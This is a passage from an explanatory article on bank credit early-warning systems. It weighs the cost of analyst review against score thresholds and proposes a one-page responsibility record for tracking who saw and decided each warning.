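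If acting early would have saved 10% of the manufacturer's €200,000 debt, failing to do so costs €20,000. At that cost, review is worth paying for before a limit cut but not before a watchlist entry. The calculation understates the value of analysts because it counts only whether the bank acts. An analyst who finds that the wholesaler needs a higher limit rather than a lower one adds value that doesn't appear in either table.

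The bank should also compare its analysts with a stricter threshold, which would reduce the number of warnings at no cost. If the 250 highest scores include 110 deteriorating firms, the analysts' 130 is an improvement, but if they include 135, the bank is paying €39,000 for a slightly worse list. Results also vary by chance: with 400 dismissals, an analyst team whose true error rate is 7.5% could miss 20 deteriorating borrowers one year and 40 the next, which would move the break-even ratio from 19 to 9.

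### A one-page responsibility record

All these tests depend on knowing who did what, and so does any fair inquiry after a loss. One page per warning is enough. This is how it might look for the manufacturer:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who set the threshold? | Chief risk officer, 12 January, expecting 80% recall and 650 warnings a year |
| What caused the warning? | 10 June: income down, average overdraft use up from €90,000 to €120,000 |
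| Who saw it, and when? | Credit analyst, 11 June, 10:05 to 10:31 |
| What could she see? | Account history and earlier warnings at once; the score after her first view |
| What was her first view? | "Possible loss of a customer. Ask the relationship manager." |
| Who else gave information? | Relationship manager, by phone, 11 June: "seasonal". No document |
| Who could act? | The analyst could close the warning or propose a watchlist entry; the credit committee could change the limit |
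| Who decided, and why? | The analyst closed it as a seasonal dip |
| What should happen next? | Income back to normal by 31 August |
| What did happen? | To be completed on 31 August and after 12 months |

Software can fill in the times, the figures and what was on the screen, so the analyst has only a few lines to write. Staff should be able to add a dated correction to an entry later, but not change the entry itself. If the manufacturer's income has not recovered by 31 August, the system should reopen the warning and send it to a different analyst with the June record attached.
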